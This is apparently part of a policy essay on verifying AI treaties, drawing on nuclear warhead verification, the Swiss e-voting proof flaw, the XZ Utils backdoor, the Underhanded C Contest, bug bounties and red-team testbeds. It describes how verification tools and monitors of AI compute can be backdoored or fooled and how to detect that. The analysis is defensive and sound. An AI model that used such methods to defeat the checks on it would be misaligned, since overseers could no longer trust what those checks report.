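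The usual compromise is an information barrier, equipment that measures something secret and releases only an agreed answer, such as yes or no. Some barriers test for attributes, such as whether the object contains more than 2 kilograms of plutonium. The attributes have to be broad to protect the design, which makes them easier to satisfy with a fake, as Hecla and Danagoulian point out in *Nuclear disarmament verification via resonant phenomena* (2018). Other barriers compare the object with a template, a stored measurement of a warhead that both sides accept as real. Inspectors can get such a warhead by picking one at random from a deployed missile, since a country that relies on its missiles has to arm them with real weapons. A fake is less likely to pass a template comparison, but someone has to guard the stored measurement, which is itself secret.

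### Who looks inside last

Arms control specialists distinguish certification from authentication. In certification, the host satisfies itself that the device is safe to use near a weapon and cannot store or transmit secrets. In authentication, the inspector gains confidence that the device works as described and that nobody has tampered with it.

Reassuring either the host or the inspector alone is fairly easy, according to *Simultaneous Authentication and Certification of Arms-Control Measurement Systems*, a Los Alamos paper by MacArthur, Hauck and Thron (2012). Reassuring both is harder because each side wants the last private look at the device. If the host examines it alone just before the measurement, the inspector has to worry that the host added a switch. If the inspector examines it alone afterward, the host has to worry about a transmitter.

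The New START treaty between the United States and Russia shows how much one side may have to concede. Its inspectors could bring neutron detectors, but they had to send them 30 days ahead. The host could then spend up to eight hours partly dismantling the equipment with the inspector present, and kept it in its own storage between uses. *Differential fuzz testing to detect tampering in sensor systems* (Vavrek, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) explains that inspectors mostly checked that the detectors still responded to a radioactive source, and did little or nothing to look for software tampering. This was tolerable because the detectors only counted neutrons, mainly to confirm that an object was not nuclear. An instrument that had to recognize a warhead would be more complex and more tempting to rig.

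MacArthur and colleagues list what the host and the inspector would each want from the design, and most items appear on both lists. Both want a device with few functions, parts they can inspect fully, and documents detailed enough for an outsider to build a copy. Each also wants to understand any component the other adds. Either side can veto the device, and the host of one visit will be the inspector on the next.

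### Measuring each other's explosions

In 1988, the United States and the Soviet Union found a way to verify the size of nuclear tests together without sharing an instrument. The Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974 limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. Neither country had ratified it, and the US government called Soviet violations "likely".

The dispute was about how to estimate the size of an explosion from distant seismographs. Van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, give the basic formula:

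magnitude = A + B × log(yield) + correction.

A and B come from past tests of known size, and the correction allows for how well the local rock transmits shocks. The American formula relied heavily on tests in Nevada, where hot rock deep underground weakens the signal. When analysts applied it to an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska in 1965, they got 300 kilotons. Soviet test sites also transmitted shocks better than Nevada, so the uncorrected formula overestimated the size of Soviet explosions. An error as large, proportionally, as the one in Alaska would make a legal 150-kiloton Soviet test look like one of more than 560 kilotons.

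Washington wanted to measure the yield of nuclear tests with an on-site method called CORRTEX. Engineers bury a cable in a hole roughly 50 feet from the one that holds the bomb. The shock wave crushes and short-circuits the cable, and the speed at which this happens indicates the yield, as *Test ban compliance* explains. Moscow preferred seismographs. In 1987, the governments sent weapons scientists to Geneva to help the diplomats, and the two sides agreed to compare their methods on real explosions, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*.

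The Joint Verification Experiment consisted of one explosion in Nevada on August 17, 1988, and another at Semipalatinsk in Soviet Kazakhstan on September 14. The planned yields were between 100 and 150 kilotons, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.S.-Soviet Pact Calls for Joint Blast Verification System Tests*. Teams from both countries attended both explosions with their own monitoring equipment. On the day of the second test, the US government announced that the experiments had shown CORRTEX to be effective and nonintrusive (Reagan Library, 1988). However, the US was promoting the method, and the announcement came too soon for a careful comparison of the readings.

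The political result is clearer. George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev signed new verification rules for the treaty on June 1, 1990, the Senate consented unanimously that September, and ratification followed on December 11. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation credits this result to the success of the experiments. Van der Vink and Paine think ratification was delayed less by verification problems than by American officials who wanted to keep testing weapons and exaggerated the uncertainties. They write that, with the best available correction, the Soviet tests had been consistent with the limit all along. On their account, the experiments resolved a technical doubt and also took away those officials' excuse for delay.

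The arrangement resembles Cankaya's low-trust design more than a jointly built device. Each government could rely on its own instruments, and the host could hardly fake an explosion for only one team's equipment. Secrecy was still a concern because a cable so close to a bomb might record more than its yield. The Arms Control Association's *Verification on the Road to Zero* describes the experiment as the first demonstration of a technological information barrier for protecting warhead designs.

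### Prototypes that no treaty used

Under the Trilateral Initiative, from 1996 to 2002, the United States, Russia and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear inspectorate, worked on an instrument for checking plutonium from weapons without revealing its classified properties. Scientists at Russia's weapons laboratory in Sarov designed one device, AVNG, with support from Los Alamos and Livermore. It tested whether plutonium was present, whether there was more than 2 kilograms of it, and whether its ratio of plutonium-240 to plutonium-239 was below 0.1, as it is in weapons material.

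After the initiative ended, the two countries completed AVNG under another agreement and demonstrated it at Sarov in June 2009 with plutonium samples of several kilograms, according to Yan and Glaser in *The Challenge of Nuclear Warhead Verification For Arms Control and Disarmament*. An American team had shown Russian officials a different device at Los Alamos in August 2000. That device checked six attributes and needed five computers, which gave both sides a lot of hardware and software to examine.

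One planned use for such devices was to check plutonium stored at Mayak in Russia. Russia eventually decided to store only plutonium that it had converted into an unclassified form, so nobody needed the attribute checks there. The demonstrations showed that the engineering could work, but neither government had to rely on the other's device to verify a treaty. MacArthur and colleagues regard AVNG as a partial demonstration of joint development, which they think can be very effective at convincing inspectors of what a device can do.

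The UK-Norway Initiative, begun in 2007, was the first attempt by a country with nuclear weapons and one without them to develop an information barrier together. The partners' first prototype detected cobalt-60, a stand-in for weapons material, and their second was designed to measure the ratio of two kinds of plutonium. For trials, they built a mock bomb called Odin containing ordinary radioactive sources, so that the engineers could discuss every detail without revealing secrets. The second prototype used a simple 8-bit processor, and the partners published its software and circuit diagrams. Reviewers could still miss a flaw planted in a published design, so the next section describes a coding contest on warhead checks. Britain and Norway are also NATO allies, so their success is weak evidence of how rivals would behave.

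China also has its own information barrier, completed in 2011 by an institute of the China Academy of Engineering Physics, the country's warhead laboratory. It works much like the American one from 2000 and also checks whether the object is symmetrical. Yan worked at that institute and wrote the review with Glaser at Princeton, which is a small example of cooperation. They found that countries with nuclear weapons had each gained a lot of experience separately but had no common standards. They proposed a shared test object, an agreed minimum set of attributes and a joint effort to design a barrier that inspectors could authenticate. For AI, a public model could serve as the shared test object from the start.

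*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) found that thirty years of research had produced no system that met both conditions for viability: the host must allow it to measure classified items, and the inspector must have high confidence in the result.

### Old chips, or none

Kütt and Glaser blame distrust of the electronics and propose using processors from the 1970s. They built a prototype from an Apple IIe, a home computer of the early 1980s. Its 6502 processor has 4,237 transistors, while a modern processor has billions. Hobbyists have photographed the chip, worked out its whole circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors.

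They give two reasons for trusting such a chip. It has so little power that a saboteur would struggle to fit a hidden function into it, and its makers in the 1970s could hardly have planted a flaw to defeat an inspection device that nobody had yet designed.

The prototype records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two to three minutes, and sorts them into 12 energy ranges. It then compares the measured count in each range, M, with the template's count, T, and adds up the differences:

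χ² = Σ (M − T)² / T.

If the template has 10,000 counts in one range and the detector records 10,300, that range adds 300²/10,000, or 9, to the total. A large total means the object doesn't match. In the test, the reference item was a cobalt-60 source and the fake was the same source with some weak caesium-137 added. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the two sets of results did not overlap. They did not test the device on a real warhead. The program is only about 4,000 bytes long.

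The old processor still leaves some doubts. A company still makes the 6502, so inspectors would have to confirm a chip's age or check its circuit with x-rays. The prototype also needs newly built cards to power the detector and digitize its signals. *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) adds that vintage computers run software, which someone has to authenticate. It proposes doing the sensitive processing in analog circuits. In its demonstration, the method could tell highly enriched uranium from a fake made of depleted uranium.

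Physicists have also tried to avoid measuring the secret. Suppose 400 neutrons would pass through a real warhead to a certain detector. In a Princeton method that Yan and Glaser describe, the host secretly preloads that detector with 600 counts, so that a real warhead brings the total to an agreed 1,000. The inspector sees 1,000 and learns nothing about the 400. The host could choose a preload that brings a fake to 1,000 instead, so the inspector picks at random which preloaded detectors measure the reference warhead and which measure the object in question. In computer simulations, Hecla and Danagoulian get a similar effect with a block of material shaped so that the block and the warhead's core together look like a flat plate.

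These methods reduce the amount of electronics that both sides have to trust. Cankaya's glass splitters and one-way links do the same for AI.

### Picking a unit at random

Random selection is another way around the problem of the last private look. In MacArthur and colleagues' version, the two sides develop the device together and make several identical units. The host certifies all of them. The inspector then picks one at random for use and takes one or more others home to dismantle, while the rest go into storage under a joint seal. The host has the last private look at the unit in use, but doesn't know at the time which unit that will be. The inspector gets private access only to units that will never go near a warhead, so the host doesn't have to worry about the inspector tampering with them.

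Suppose the inspector uses one of ten units and dismantles three others, and that dismantling always reveals tampering. If the host has rigged two units, the chance that the inspector uses a rigged one is 2/10. One of the other nine is then rigged, and the chance that it isn't among the three dismantled is 6/9. The host's chance of success is therefore 2/10 × 6/9, or 13.3%.

| Units the host rigs | Chance that dismantling exposes the host | Chance that a rigged unit goes into use and the host escapes |
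|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30% | 10% |
| 2 | 53% | 13.3% |
| 3 | 71% | 12.5% |
| 5 | 92% | 6% |
| 8 or more | 100% | 0% |

In the remaining cases, every rigged unit stays in storage. The host's best option is to rig two units, but it is then more likely to be caught than to succeed. Dismantling all nine spare units would reduce the host's best chance of success only to 10%, because it could still rig one unit and hope that the inspector chose that one for use.

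The method does not catch a flaw that the saboteur planted in the shared design, because all ten units contain it and the dismantled ones will match the drawings. It also depends on how well the inspector's laboratory can recognize tampering. If the laboratory misses half of the rigged units it dismantles, the 53% in the table falls to 28%. Each side also has to keep careful custody of the equipment, which MacArthur and colleagues warn can be cumbersome and expensive, with practical details that are not well understood.

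An AI treaty could use random selection for network taps, which are fairly cheap and simple. Random selection would help much less with the advanced chips in a replay cluster, because nobody can fully inspect the chips they take home.

A more recent idea is to split the device between the two sides. *Improving Trust in Information Barriers through Separate Provisioning of Hardware and Firmware* (Brotz, Polack and colleagues, 2024) describes a design from Sandia National Laboratories in which the host supplies the hardware that processes the secret data and the inspector supplies the program that runs on it. Each side also supplies its own unit for reading the result. The host's hardware is meant to keep the inspector's program from sending secrets out, but the inspector still has to make sure that the hardware runs the program faithfully.

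### Can anyone prove that a device is clean?

In arguing against mutually trusted chips, Cankaya cites Yan and Glaser's review for the claim that there is no accepted way to prove an electronic system has no vulnerabilities. The conference version of the review doesn't contain that statement. It makes the weaker point that fears of hidden trapdoors and leaks are "serious obstacles" to adopting information barriers.

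Other specialists support the substance of the claim. Vavrek and colleagues call authentication "an open problem in arms control". *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* finds that nobody can currently do a complete physical inspection of digital hardware with features smaller than a micron. Anderson, Irvine and Schell, writing about sabotaged computer systems in general, treat proving that no flaw has been planted as the most fundamental part of the security problem. Rice's theorem adds a mathematical reason for doubt, because it shows that no single procedure can correctly decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given kind of behavior. A general certification test with a time limit will therefore sometimes be wrong or inconclusive.

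The theorem doesn't rule out proofs about particular programs, and engineers have produced them for small ones such as seL4. The claim therefore holds for complete modern systems but is too strong for some of their parts. Even a sound proof helps a treaty only if both governments accept it and believe that the machine being used matches it. Cankaya's remark that researchers succeeded with extremely simple chips may overstate their success, since Kütt and Glaser found no system, simple or complex, that had satisfied both host and inspector.

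Testing can still catch some tampering. Vavrek and colleagues run a detector through a secret sequence of random settings before the host receives it, then repeat the sequence when the detector comes back. In one simulated attack, malicious code duplicated 10% of the gamma-ray counts during the inspection, which would let a warhead pass with a tenth of its fissile material missing. The method detected this attack and one other. But the method relies on the device being clean during the first test, so it wouldn't reveal a backdoor that one partner had built in from the start.

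### How far the comparison with AI goes

*Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) finds plausible similarities between verifying nuclear agreements and verifying AI agreements. Both involve well-resourced adversaries, sensitive information, companies as well as governments, and national stocks of items that also have peaceful uses. The paper predicted that states would accept less of a burden from verification for AI than for nuclear weapons, because AI security was then a low priority. The US-China talks of 2026 suggest that the priority has risen, though neither government has offered to accept inspections.

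The biggest difference is that replay needs far more computation. A warhead check can run on a 6502 because it only has to sort and compare a few hundred thousand counts, while replay has to run a large AI model. Even if a 6502 performed one operation per tick of its 1-megahertz clock, it would take almost 13 years to do what an H100 does in a second at the speed assumed earlier. The 6502 is also thousands of times too slow to read the traffic on a fast data center link. An old processor might still do the final comparison in Cankaya's audit room, since it could compare two 4,000-character answers in about a tenth of a second.

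Another difference is how often the software changes. A warhead check can use the same short program for decades, because plutonium doesn't change. AI developers release new models and update the software that runs them every month or so, and each update gives both sides something new to certify and authenticate. A review as long as New START's 30-day notice period would end at about the time the next version arrived. Engineers could limit the problem by freezing the design of the taps and the small computer that does the comparing, and letting only the software on the fast, untrusted chips change.

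AI verification also has some advantages over warhead verification. Testing a warhead instrument properly takes kilograms of plutonium at the host's site, but each side can test a replay cluster at home with public models. A warhead check has to tolerate small differences because radioactive decay is random, but exact replay doesn't have to.

These advantages apply only to claims about what a computer did. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear verification relies on physical measurements that experts can check against objective standards, while nobody has a comparable way to detect an AI system's harmful effects before they happen. A trusted device could confirm that a cluster ran an approved model, but it couldn't show whether that model was safe.

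For decades, nuclear negotiators avoided the problem of verifying warheads by limiting missiles, which they could count without a shared instrument. AI negotiators could likewise start with limits that simple equipment can check, such as a requirement to keep certain chips switched off, even if those limits cover less than the negotiators would like.

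## Do open development and bug bounties find planted flaws?

Britain and Norway published the software and circuit diagrams of their warhead detector, but publishing a design only gives people a chance to find a planted flaw. The remedy that Bucknall and colleagues propose for verification backdoors, open development with large bug bounties, depends on four assumptions:

- Outsiders can see everything that matters.
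- Enough skilled people look.
- People who find a flaw report it instead of selling it or keeping it to themselves.
- The data center installs exactly what the reviewers examined.

A backdoor can survive if any of these is false. Nobody seems to have tested all four on AI verification equipment, so the best evidence comes from a voting system, a compression tool and a programming contest.

### The Swiss voting system

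In 2018, Swiss Post, the national postal service, proposed an online voting system, with software from the company Scytl, that a canton could offer to all its voters. To keep ballots secret, several servers shuffle the encrypted votes before they are decrypted. A dishonest server could swap votes while shuffling, so each server must give a zero-knowledge proof that its output contains the same votes as its input. The auditors who check these proofs are in much the same position as a verifier checking a data center.

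Swiss law required Swiss Post to publish the code, which it did on February 7, 2019. Less than five weeks later, *Ceci n'est pas une preuve*, by Lewis, Pereira and Teague, described a way to cheat. The proofs relied on certain numbers, and nothing in the system showed how they were generated. As with the constants in Dual_EC, whoever generated the numbers could know a secret relationship between them. A server with that secret could change votes and still produce a proof that passed. Haines, Lewis and colleagues described several more attacks in *How not to prove your election outcome* and published false proofs that the system's own code accepted. One weakness was also in an older version that four cantons had used in real votes, and another was in a system used in an Australian state election.

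The flaw would have worked as a verification backdoor, but there is no public evidence that anyone planted it. Haines and colleagues attribute the failures to mistakes. A saboteur might have hidden the flaw better. According to Swiss Post's *Error in the source code discovered and rectified*, an attacker would also have needed control of Swiss Post's secured computers and help from several insiders. Those requirements are less reassuring for a treaty, because a state cheating in its own data center would meet both.

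Swiss Post also said that the flaw had been identified in 2017 but that Scytl had not fully corrected it. Scytl (2019) disputed this. If Swiss Post is right, publication led to the fix for a flaw that private review had already found.

The bounty program contributed much less. From February 25 to March 24, Swiss Post invited hackers to attack a running copy of the system. It offered 100 to 50,000 Swiss francs per report, up to a total of 150,000 francs, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Vote électronique* (2019). Changing votes without detection would earn at least 30,000 francs, according to iTnews' *Swiss government invites public to find holes in e-voting system*. PortSwigger's *Researchers discovered 16 ‘minor’ vulnerabilities in controversial online voting system* reports that 3,186 people registered, 822 requested voting cards and 80 submitted 173 reports. Swiss Post accepted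 16 reports, all in the lowest category, and paid about $2,000 in total. Participants had no direct access to the servers behind the website, so they had little opportunity to attack the vote count.

Swiss Post received 84 reports, three of them critical, through a separate channel for comments on the source code, according to its *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019). The terms of access to that code nearly kept out the people who found the worst flaw. Anyone who wanted an official copy had to agree not to publish a vulnerability until 45 days after last discussing it with the owners. Lewis (2019) says the researchers refused to sign but contacted Swiss Post as a courtesy. They worked from copies circulating online and did not seek the reward.

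Swiss Post withdrew the system from the May 2019 votes. Federal rules now require published code and documentation, a permanent bug bounty and an independent examination commissioned by the government, according to the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Examination of systems*. The bounty has since produced modest results. In the 2025 public test, nobody reported a problem with the cryptography or the source code, and Swiss Post paid out €500, according to its *Results from the 2025 public intrusion test*. In July 2026, testers sent in 85 reports. Swiss Post confirmed six, none of them critical, and paid about 38,000 francs, according to Dauner's *Hacker test passed* (2026).

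An earlier private bounty did turn up a cryptographic flaw that could have let an attacker recover the codes voters use to check their votes. Swiss Post's *Results from the private bug bounty programme* names the finder as Thomas Haines, the lead author of the paper on false proofs. Haines and Olivier Pereira, another of its authors, have also examined the system for the government. The same people keep reappearing, which suggests that very few are able and willing to find such flaws. Even Haines and Pereira did not check all the latest changes, because there were more than 100,000 lines of them, according to their *Final Report on Releases 1.5.0, 1.5.1, and 1.5.2* (2026).

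### The XZ Utils backdoor

XZ Utils is a free compression tool that many Linux systems rely on. For years, Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In October 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful fixes. The following spring, other accounts started complaining that Collin was too slow and urging him to hand over control. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), many of these accounts were probably fakes created to pressure him.

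Collin, who had told the critics about his mental health problems, gradually gave Jia Tan more responsibility. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly, without anyone else's approval (The Intercept, 2024). In March 2023, Jia Tan arranged to receive the bug reports from a Google service that automatically tests open-source software.

In February 2024, after more than two years of apparently honest work, Jia Tan released a version with a backdoor. The backdoor let an attacker run commands on some Linux machines without logging in. Test versions of Debian and Fedora, two major Linux systems, soon included it.

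Andres Freund, a database engineer, noticed that remote logins were using an unusual amount of processor time. In a test, a failed login took 0.8 seconds instead of 0.3. He traced the delay to XZ Utils and warned the public on March 29, 34 days after the doctored version was released. Most Linux users had not yet received that version. Freund wrote in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise* (2024) that he was not a security researcher.

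Openness helped, because Freund could compare versions and study the code. But he was investigating a slow login, not reviewing XZ Utils, and a more careful saboteur might have avoided causing the delay. We also can't estimate from this case how often such sabotage succeeds, since we only know about the backdoors that people have found.

Earlier incidents had shown that popular software can have very few reviewers. *Poison in the Well* (Lohn, 2021) describes Heartbleed, an accidental flaw in the encryption tool OpenSSL. Only a handful of volunteers maintained OpenSSL, yet at least 44 of the 100 most popular websites were vulnerable when the flaw became public in 2014. The paper also describes Event-Stream, a code library with two million downloads a week. Its tired author handed it to another volunteer, who promptly added code to steal Bitcoin.

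A verification project could pay its maintainers and require engineers from both countries to approve every change. This would remove the pressure that Jia Tan exploited, but the project would still knowingly give a rival's engineers the kind of access that Jia Tan spent two years earning. A long record of good work would be weak evidence that an engineer's next change was safe. The approvers would have to treat every change with the same suspicion, including fixes to test files and packaging scripts that reviewers usually skip.

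The project could also make discoveries like Freund's less dependent on luck. Engineers could record how much time and power each operation normally takes, then investigate any unexplained increase.

### A contest in hiding faults

The Underhanded C Contest asked programmers to write code that looks innocent but secretly misbehaves. In earlier contests, the code had to do things like miscount votes or skim money from transactions. For the 2015 contest, organizer Scott Craver worked with the Nuclear Threat Initiative, an American nonprofit, on an arms control problem. Entrants had to write a short warhead-checking program that would accept a fake under conditions a cheating state could arrange.

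*Results of the 2015 Underhanded C Contest* (Craver, 2016) reports more than 40 entries, all of high quality. The judges looked for short, readable programs whose faults could pass for honest mistakes. Linus Åkesson of Sweden won the $1,000 prize. In Nuclear Threat Initiative's *"Underhanded C" Contest Highlights Challenges For Nuclear Arms Control Verification Technologies*, Craver says the winning program "looks completely innocent, simple, short and readable". The organization's vice president for scientific affairs warned that a program like it could let states take credit for disarmament without disarming. The organization found no standards for writing or reviewing arms control software, and no consensus on how to develop software both sides could trust.

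The contest weakens a common argument for simple devices. A short program is easier to review than a long one, but reviewers can still miss a fault in it. The contest also shows that sabotage is hard to prove, because a planted fault can look like an ordinary mistake.

The results don't show how often a reviewer would miss such a fault, because the judges knew that every program was supposed to contain one and rewarded the best-hidden faults. A fair test would give reviewers a mix of faulty and clean programs without telling them which were which.

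### From reviewed code to installed code

Even if reviewers examine every line of source code, a flaw can still be introduced when someone turns that code into a program and installs it. In the XZ case, part of the malicious material was in the public source, inside files that looked like test data. The script that activated it was only in the release package, which most reviewers did not routinely compare with the source. *Verified Reproducible Tarballs* (2025) explains that such packages normally contain many extra files that tools generate automatically, and that checking the differences by hand is hard and boring.

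A reproducible build removes much of this work. The developers hold constant everything that could vary between builds, such as dates and tool versions, so that anyone who builds the program from the same source gets an identical file. American and Chinese engineers can each build it in their own laboratory and compare hashes, which won't match if the files differ by even one bit.

Two teams building from the doctored XZ package could have produced matching programs that both contained the backdoor. To detect it, they would have needed to compare a program built from the package with one built from the public source. Malka (2025) argues in *How NixOS and reproducible builds could have detected the xz backdoor* that such methods could have exposed the attack. Such methods wouldn't catch a flaw in the public source, because every laboratory would reproduce it.

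Matching builds also prove little if every laboratory uses the same doctored compiler, a danger Ken Thompson described. David A. Wheeler's remedy, diverse double-compiling, requires the source code of the suspect compiler, A, and an unrelated compiler, B.

1. They use B to compile A's source code. The resulting compiler, A1, should behave like A, although its instructions will differ because B translates code in its own way.
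2. They use A1 to compile A's source code again, which gives A2.
3. They compare A2 with the program that A produces when it compiles its own source code.

If A contains no hidden additions and compilation is repeatable, the two files should be identical, because compilers that behave the same way should produce the same output. A hidden addition in A would appear in A's file but not in A2, unless B contained a matching one. The rivals could choose B from a third country or repeat the test with several compilers. They would still need to read A's source code, because the test shows only that the compiler matches it.

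A formal proof can establish that code meets its specification for every possible input, which testing cannot do. In practice, though, the version analysed may differ from the one the software uses. In the Swiss case, Haines and colleagues found that a report on the system's security described a version of the decryption proof that seemed correct, while the software used another that was unsound. A treaty would therefore need the proof-checking program to read the exact source code that goes into the reproducible build.

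These methods work because software can be copied perfectly and anyone can hash a copy. A chip's logical design and layout are also files, so reviewers can publish them, test them and prove properties of them. A finished chip can't be hashed, and the inspections described earlier usually destroy it and can still miss a trojan. For a replay cluster, open development could therefore give fairly good assurance about the software, some assurance about the chip design and very little about the chips in the rack.

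### What a bounty has to pay for

A bounty has to make the search worthwhile before it can influence what someone does with a flaw. Suppose a thorough review of a verification tool takes €150,000 of a specialist's time, and the specialist sees a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw. The review breaks even only if the reward is at least

€150,000 / 0.02 = €7.5 million.

Swiss Post lists a maximum reward of €230,000, so the same review would be worthwhile only if the chance of success were above 65%. Its average reward is about €2,087, and the largest so far is €40,000. Technology companies offer more for attacks on products with a billion users. Apple, for instance, announced a top reward of $2 million in October 2025, before bonuses.

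A sponsor could instead pay the specialist €150,000 whether or not the review found anything. This would cost the same on average as the €7.5 million bounty, but few people can afford to work for a 2% chance of payment, and the chance is even lower when only the first finder gets paid. Bounties therefore suit common flaws that many people can find in a few days. Paid examiners are probably a better investment for finding a carefully hidden backdoor, which may be why the Swiss government now uses both bounties and paid examiners.

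A state that planted a backdoor might also pay anyone who found it to stay quiet. If the backdoor protected a secret training program worth billions, the state might offer $100 million. No ordinary bounty could match that, but the rival government might, since it would lose the most from the flaw.

The bounty can be smaller than the saboteur's bribe because the saboteur has to silence everyone who finds the flaw, while one report is enough to expose it. If each finder independently has an 80% chance of accepting a bribe and staying quiet, the chance that all n finders stay quiet is 0.8^n, which is 80% for one finder, 33% for five and 11% for ten. A bribed finder could also take the money and tip off the other side anonymously. But few people will find a well-hidden flaw, so bribery is most likely to work on the most dangerous flaws.

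Unlike planted flaws, accidental ones may be unknown to a state until someone sells it the details. A very large bounty could also tempt an engineer to plant a flaw and have a friend "discover" it, so the sponsors would have to trace who introduced each flaw before paying for it.

Money isn't everyone's main motive. The researchers who found the Swiss flaw gave up a possible reward and objected to limits on publishing. Valsorda's *Announcing the $12k NIST Elliptic Curves Seeds Bounty* describes a prize of $12,288 for explaining the NIST curves' seeds, tripled if the winner gave it to charity. A verification project should probably let reviewers publish whatever they find after giving engineers a short, fixed time to fix it.

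### Reviewers who miss the same things

A large crowd of reviewers will find almost any flaw only if the reviewers have different weaknesses. Advocates of open source often assume that a large crowd is enough. If each of n reviewers independently has a 5% chance of spotting a flaw, the chance that at least one spots it is 1 − 0.95^n, which is more than 99% for 100 reviewers.

Now suppose there is a 30% chance that none of the reviewers knows how to recognize this kind of flaw. A hundred software engineers might all overlook a weak constant, for example, because they assume cryptographers have checked it. The table compares the two situations. Its last row adds ten reviewers from another field, who as a group have an independent 30% chance of sharing a blind spot.

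| Reviewers | Chance of finding the flaw, no shared blind spot | Chance with a possible shared blind spot |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40% | 28% |
| 100 | 99.4% | 69.6% |
| 1,000 | Almost 100% | 70.0% |
| 100, plus 10 from another field | 99.6% | 78.1% |

If reviewers of the same kind may share a blind spot, adding 900 more of them raises the chance of finding the flaw by less than half a percentage point, while adding ten from another field raises it by more than eight points. These numbers are invented, but the Swiss results fit the pattern. Thousands of people signed up to attack the website, and three researchers who understood the cryptography found the flaw that mattered. A verification project should therefore recruit reviewers by specialty, covering at least cryptography, compilers, chip design and physical tampering, and make sure that neither country's specialists dominate any of these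 fields.

### AI reviewers in 2026

AI has made searching for flaws much cheaper. In 2026, Google's AI agents found vulnerabilities that people had overlooked for years and could scan very large programs faster than any security team, according to *Google praised AI for finding bugs. Now it has too many reports* (Keverenge, 2026). If AI cut the cost of the review in the earlier example from €150,000 to €1,500, the break-even reward would fall from €7.5 million to €75,000, well within Swiss Post's current range.

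But the same tools have overwhelmed the people who read the reports. In March, Google warned of a surge in AI-written submissions, some describing bugs that didn't exist. By early October, it had temporarily stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through its open-source bounty program (Poireault, 2026, *Google Suspends Open-Source Bug Bounty Due to AI Vulnerability Reports*). Bounty programs already rejected many reports. The Swiss federal government's programs have rejected 37% of the 1,140 reports received since August 2022, according to the country's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC).

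A flood of this kind could hide a real warning about a treaty's equipment, and a saboteur could create the flood on purpose. If a project received 1,000 reports a month and each took half an hour to assess, the work would take 500 hours a month, enough to occupy about three full-time engineers. A tired engineer might dismiss the real warning.

Verification tools have an advantage here because their most important failure, passing something they should reject, is easy to define. The project could require each reporter to submit a working example, such as a forbidden job that gets a "pass", and run it automatically on a test copy of the tool. The false proofs that Haines and colleagues published met this standard. The rule would keep out invented bugs with little effort, but it would also exclude honest reports of suspicious constants or chip features that the reporter couldn't exploit. The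 project would therefore need a separate channel for recognized specialists to report these.

Attackers can use AI too. Anyone can scan published code, and a state that finds an accidental flaw can keep it secret and exploit it later. A saboteur can also test a planted flaw against the leading models before submitting it, and rewrite it until none of them detects it. If most reviewers rely on the same few models, they will miss the flaws those models miss, so a thousand AI-assisted reviewers may find few more flaws than one would.

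Engineers can reduce these risks by using models from both countries to scan every version before they install it. They should also rescan old versions whenever better models appear, because a saboteur can test a flaw only against the models that exist when it is planted, and defenders can keep looking for as long as the treaty lasts.

### Lucid's testbed

The startup Lucid Computing is applying some of these lessons to AI verification hardware. Its *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes a project inside a government-funded research institute that runs computing clusters. Lucid builds the verification system, and the institute's red team tries to defeat it. The red team writes the test plan, which Lucid doesn't see in advance. Both agree on publication rules before testing begins, so Lucid can't suppress an embarrassing result.

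The first setup covers two servers with eight H100 chips each. It will test claims about where the chips are, what jobs they run and which model they have loaded. The red team will try to fake the chips' reports and power readings, send data out through hidden network routes and physically tamper with the equipment. Lucid wants its power-based estimates of computation to be within 10% of known values. It also aims to detect any unauthorized movement of the chips and repair every serious vulnerability found in a test cycle.

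The project is due to last 18 months and produce an open design that others can reuse. Lucid acknowledges that 16 chips are far from a frontier cluster and that its system is not ready for a treaty. According to Lucid Computing's *AI Infrastructure Field Guide*, the company separately offers qualified researchers free access to a small test site in Sunnyvale, California, if they commit to publishing their results.

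The testbed improves on an ordinary bounty because the institute's red team doesn't depend on prizes for its income and can attack the physical equipment as well as the published code. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* (2026) also emphasizes publishing negative findings and letting the red team control the test plan. But Lucid is trying to build a system that works, so the red team will learn how well the design resists outside attacks, not whether reviewers would notice that one of the designers had sabotaged it.

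### A trial with known flaws

A better test would have some of the designers plant flaws. Two teams would build a simple network tap and a replay checker using public models and ordinary hardware, and a few engineers on each team would secretly sabotage the design. These saboteurs would have to justify their design choices to their colleagues, as Aarne and Petrie recommend, and get their flaws through the normal approval process. Before the review began, each saboteur would give a neutral organizer a hash of a file describing the flaw, so that nobody could later change the description without being detected.

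The organizer would then give different versions of the tools to separate groups of reviewers. One group would work in public for bounties, another would receive a salary, and a third would consist of AI models with a small human staff. Some versions would have no planted flaws, and the reviewers wouldn't know which. The flaws in the other versions should cover every layer, from the specification and constants to the compiled program and the finished chips. For each group, the organizer would record the share of flaws found, the cost, the time taken and the number of false alarms.

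The trial would need many flaws. If a group found all 20 hidden flaws, the sampling formula given earlier would support only the claim, with 95% confidence, that the group misses fewer than about 14% of similar flaws. To bring that limit below 5%, the group would have to find all 59 of 59 hidden flaws. The flaws would also have to vary, since 59 versions of the same trick would test only one skill.

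Even a large trial would probably overstate how reliably reviewers catch planted flaws, so a poor result would be more informative than a good one. Intelligence agencies are unlikely to reveal their best methods for an experiment, and an organizer can't realistically test whether someone would refuse a $100 million bribe.

The results for each layer would matter more than the overall score. If reviewers found nearly all the flaws in the code but few in the chips, the rivals could write the software together and each run it on hardware from its own suppliers. If paid specialists did much better than bounty hunters, governments should spend the prize money on salaries. And if many flaws in simple, published code went undetected in every kind of review, neither government should rely on a jointly built tool unless it can check the results with a separate device of its own.
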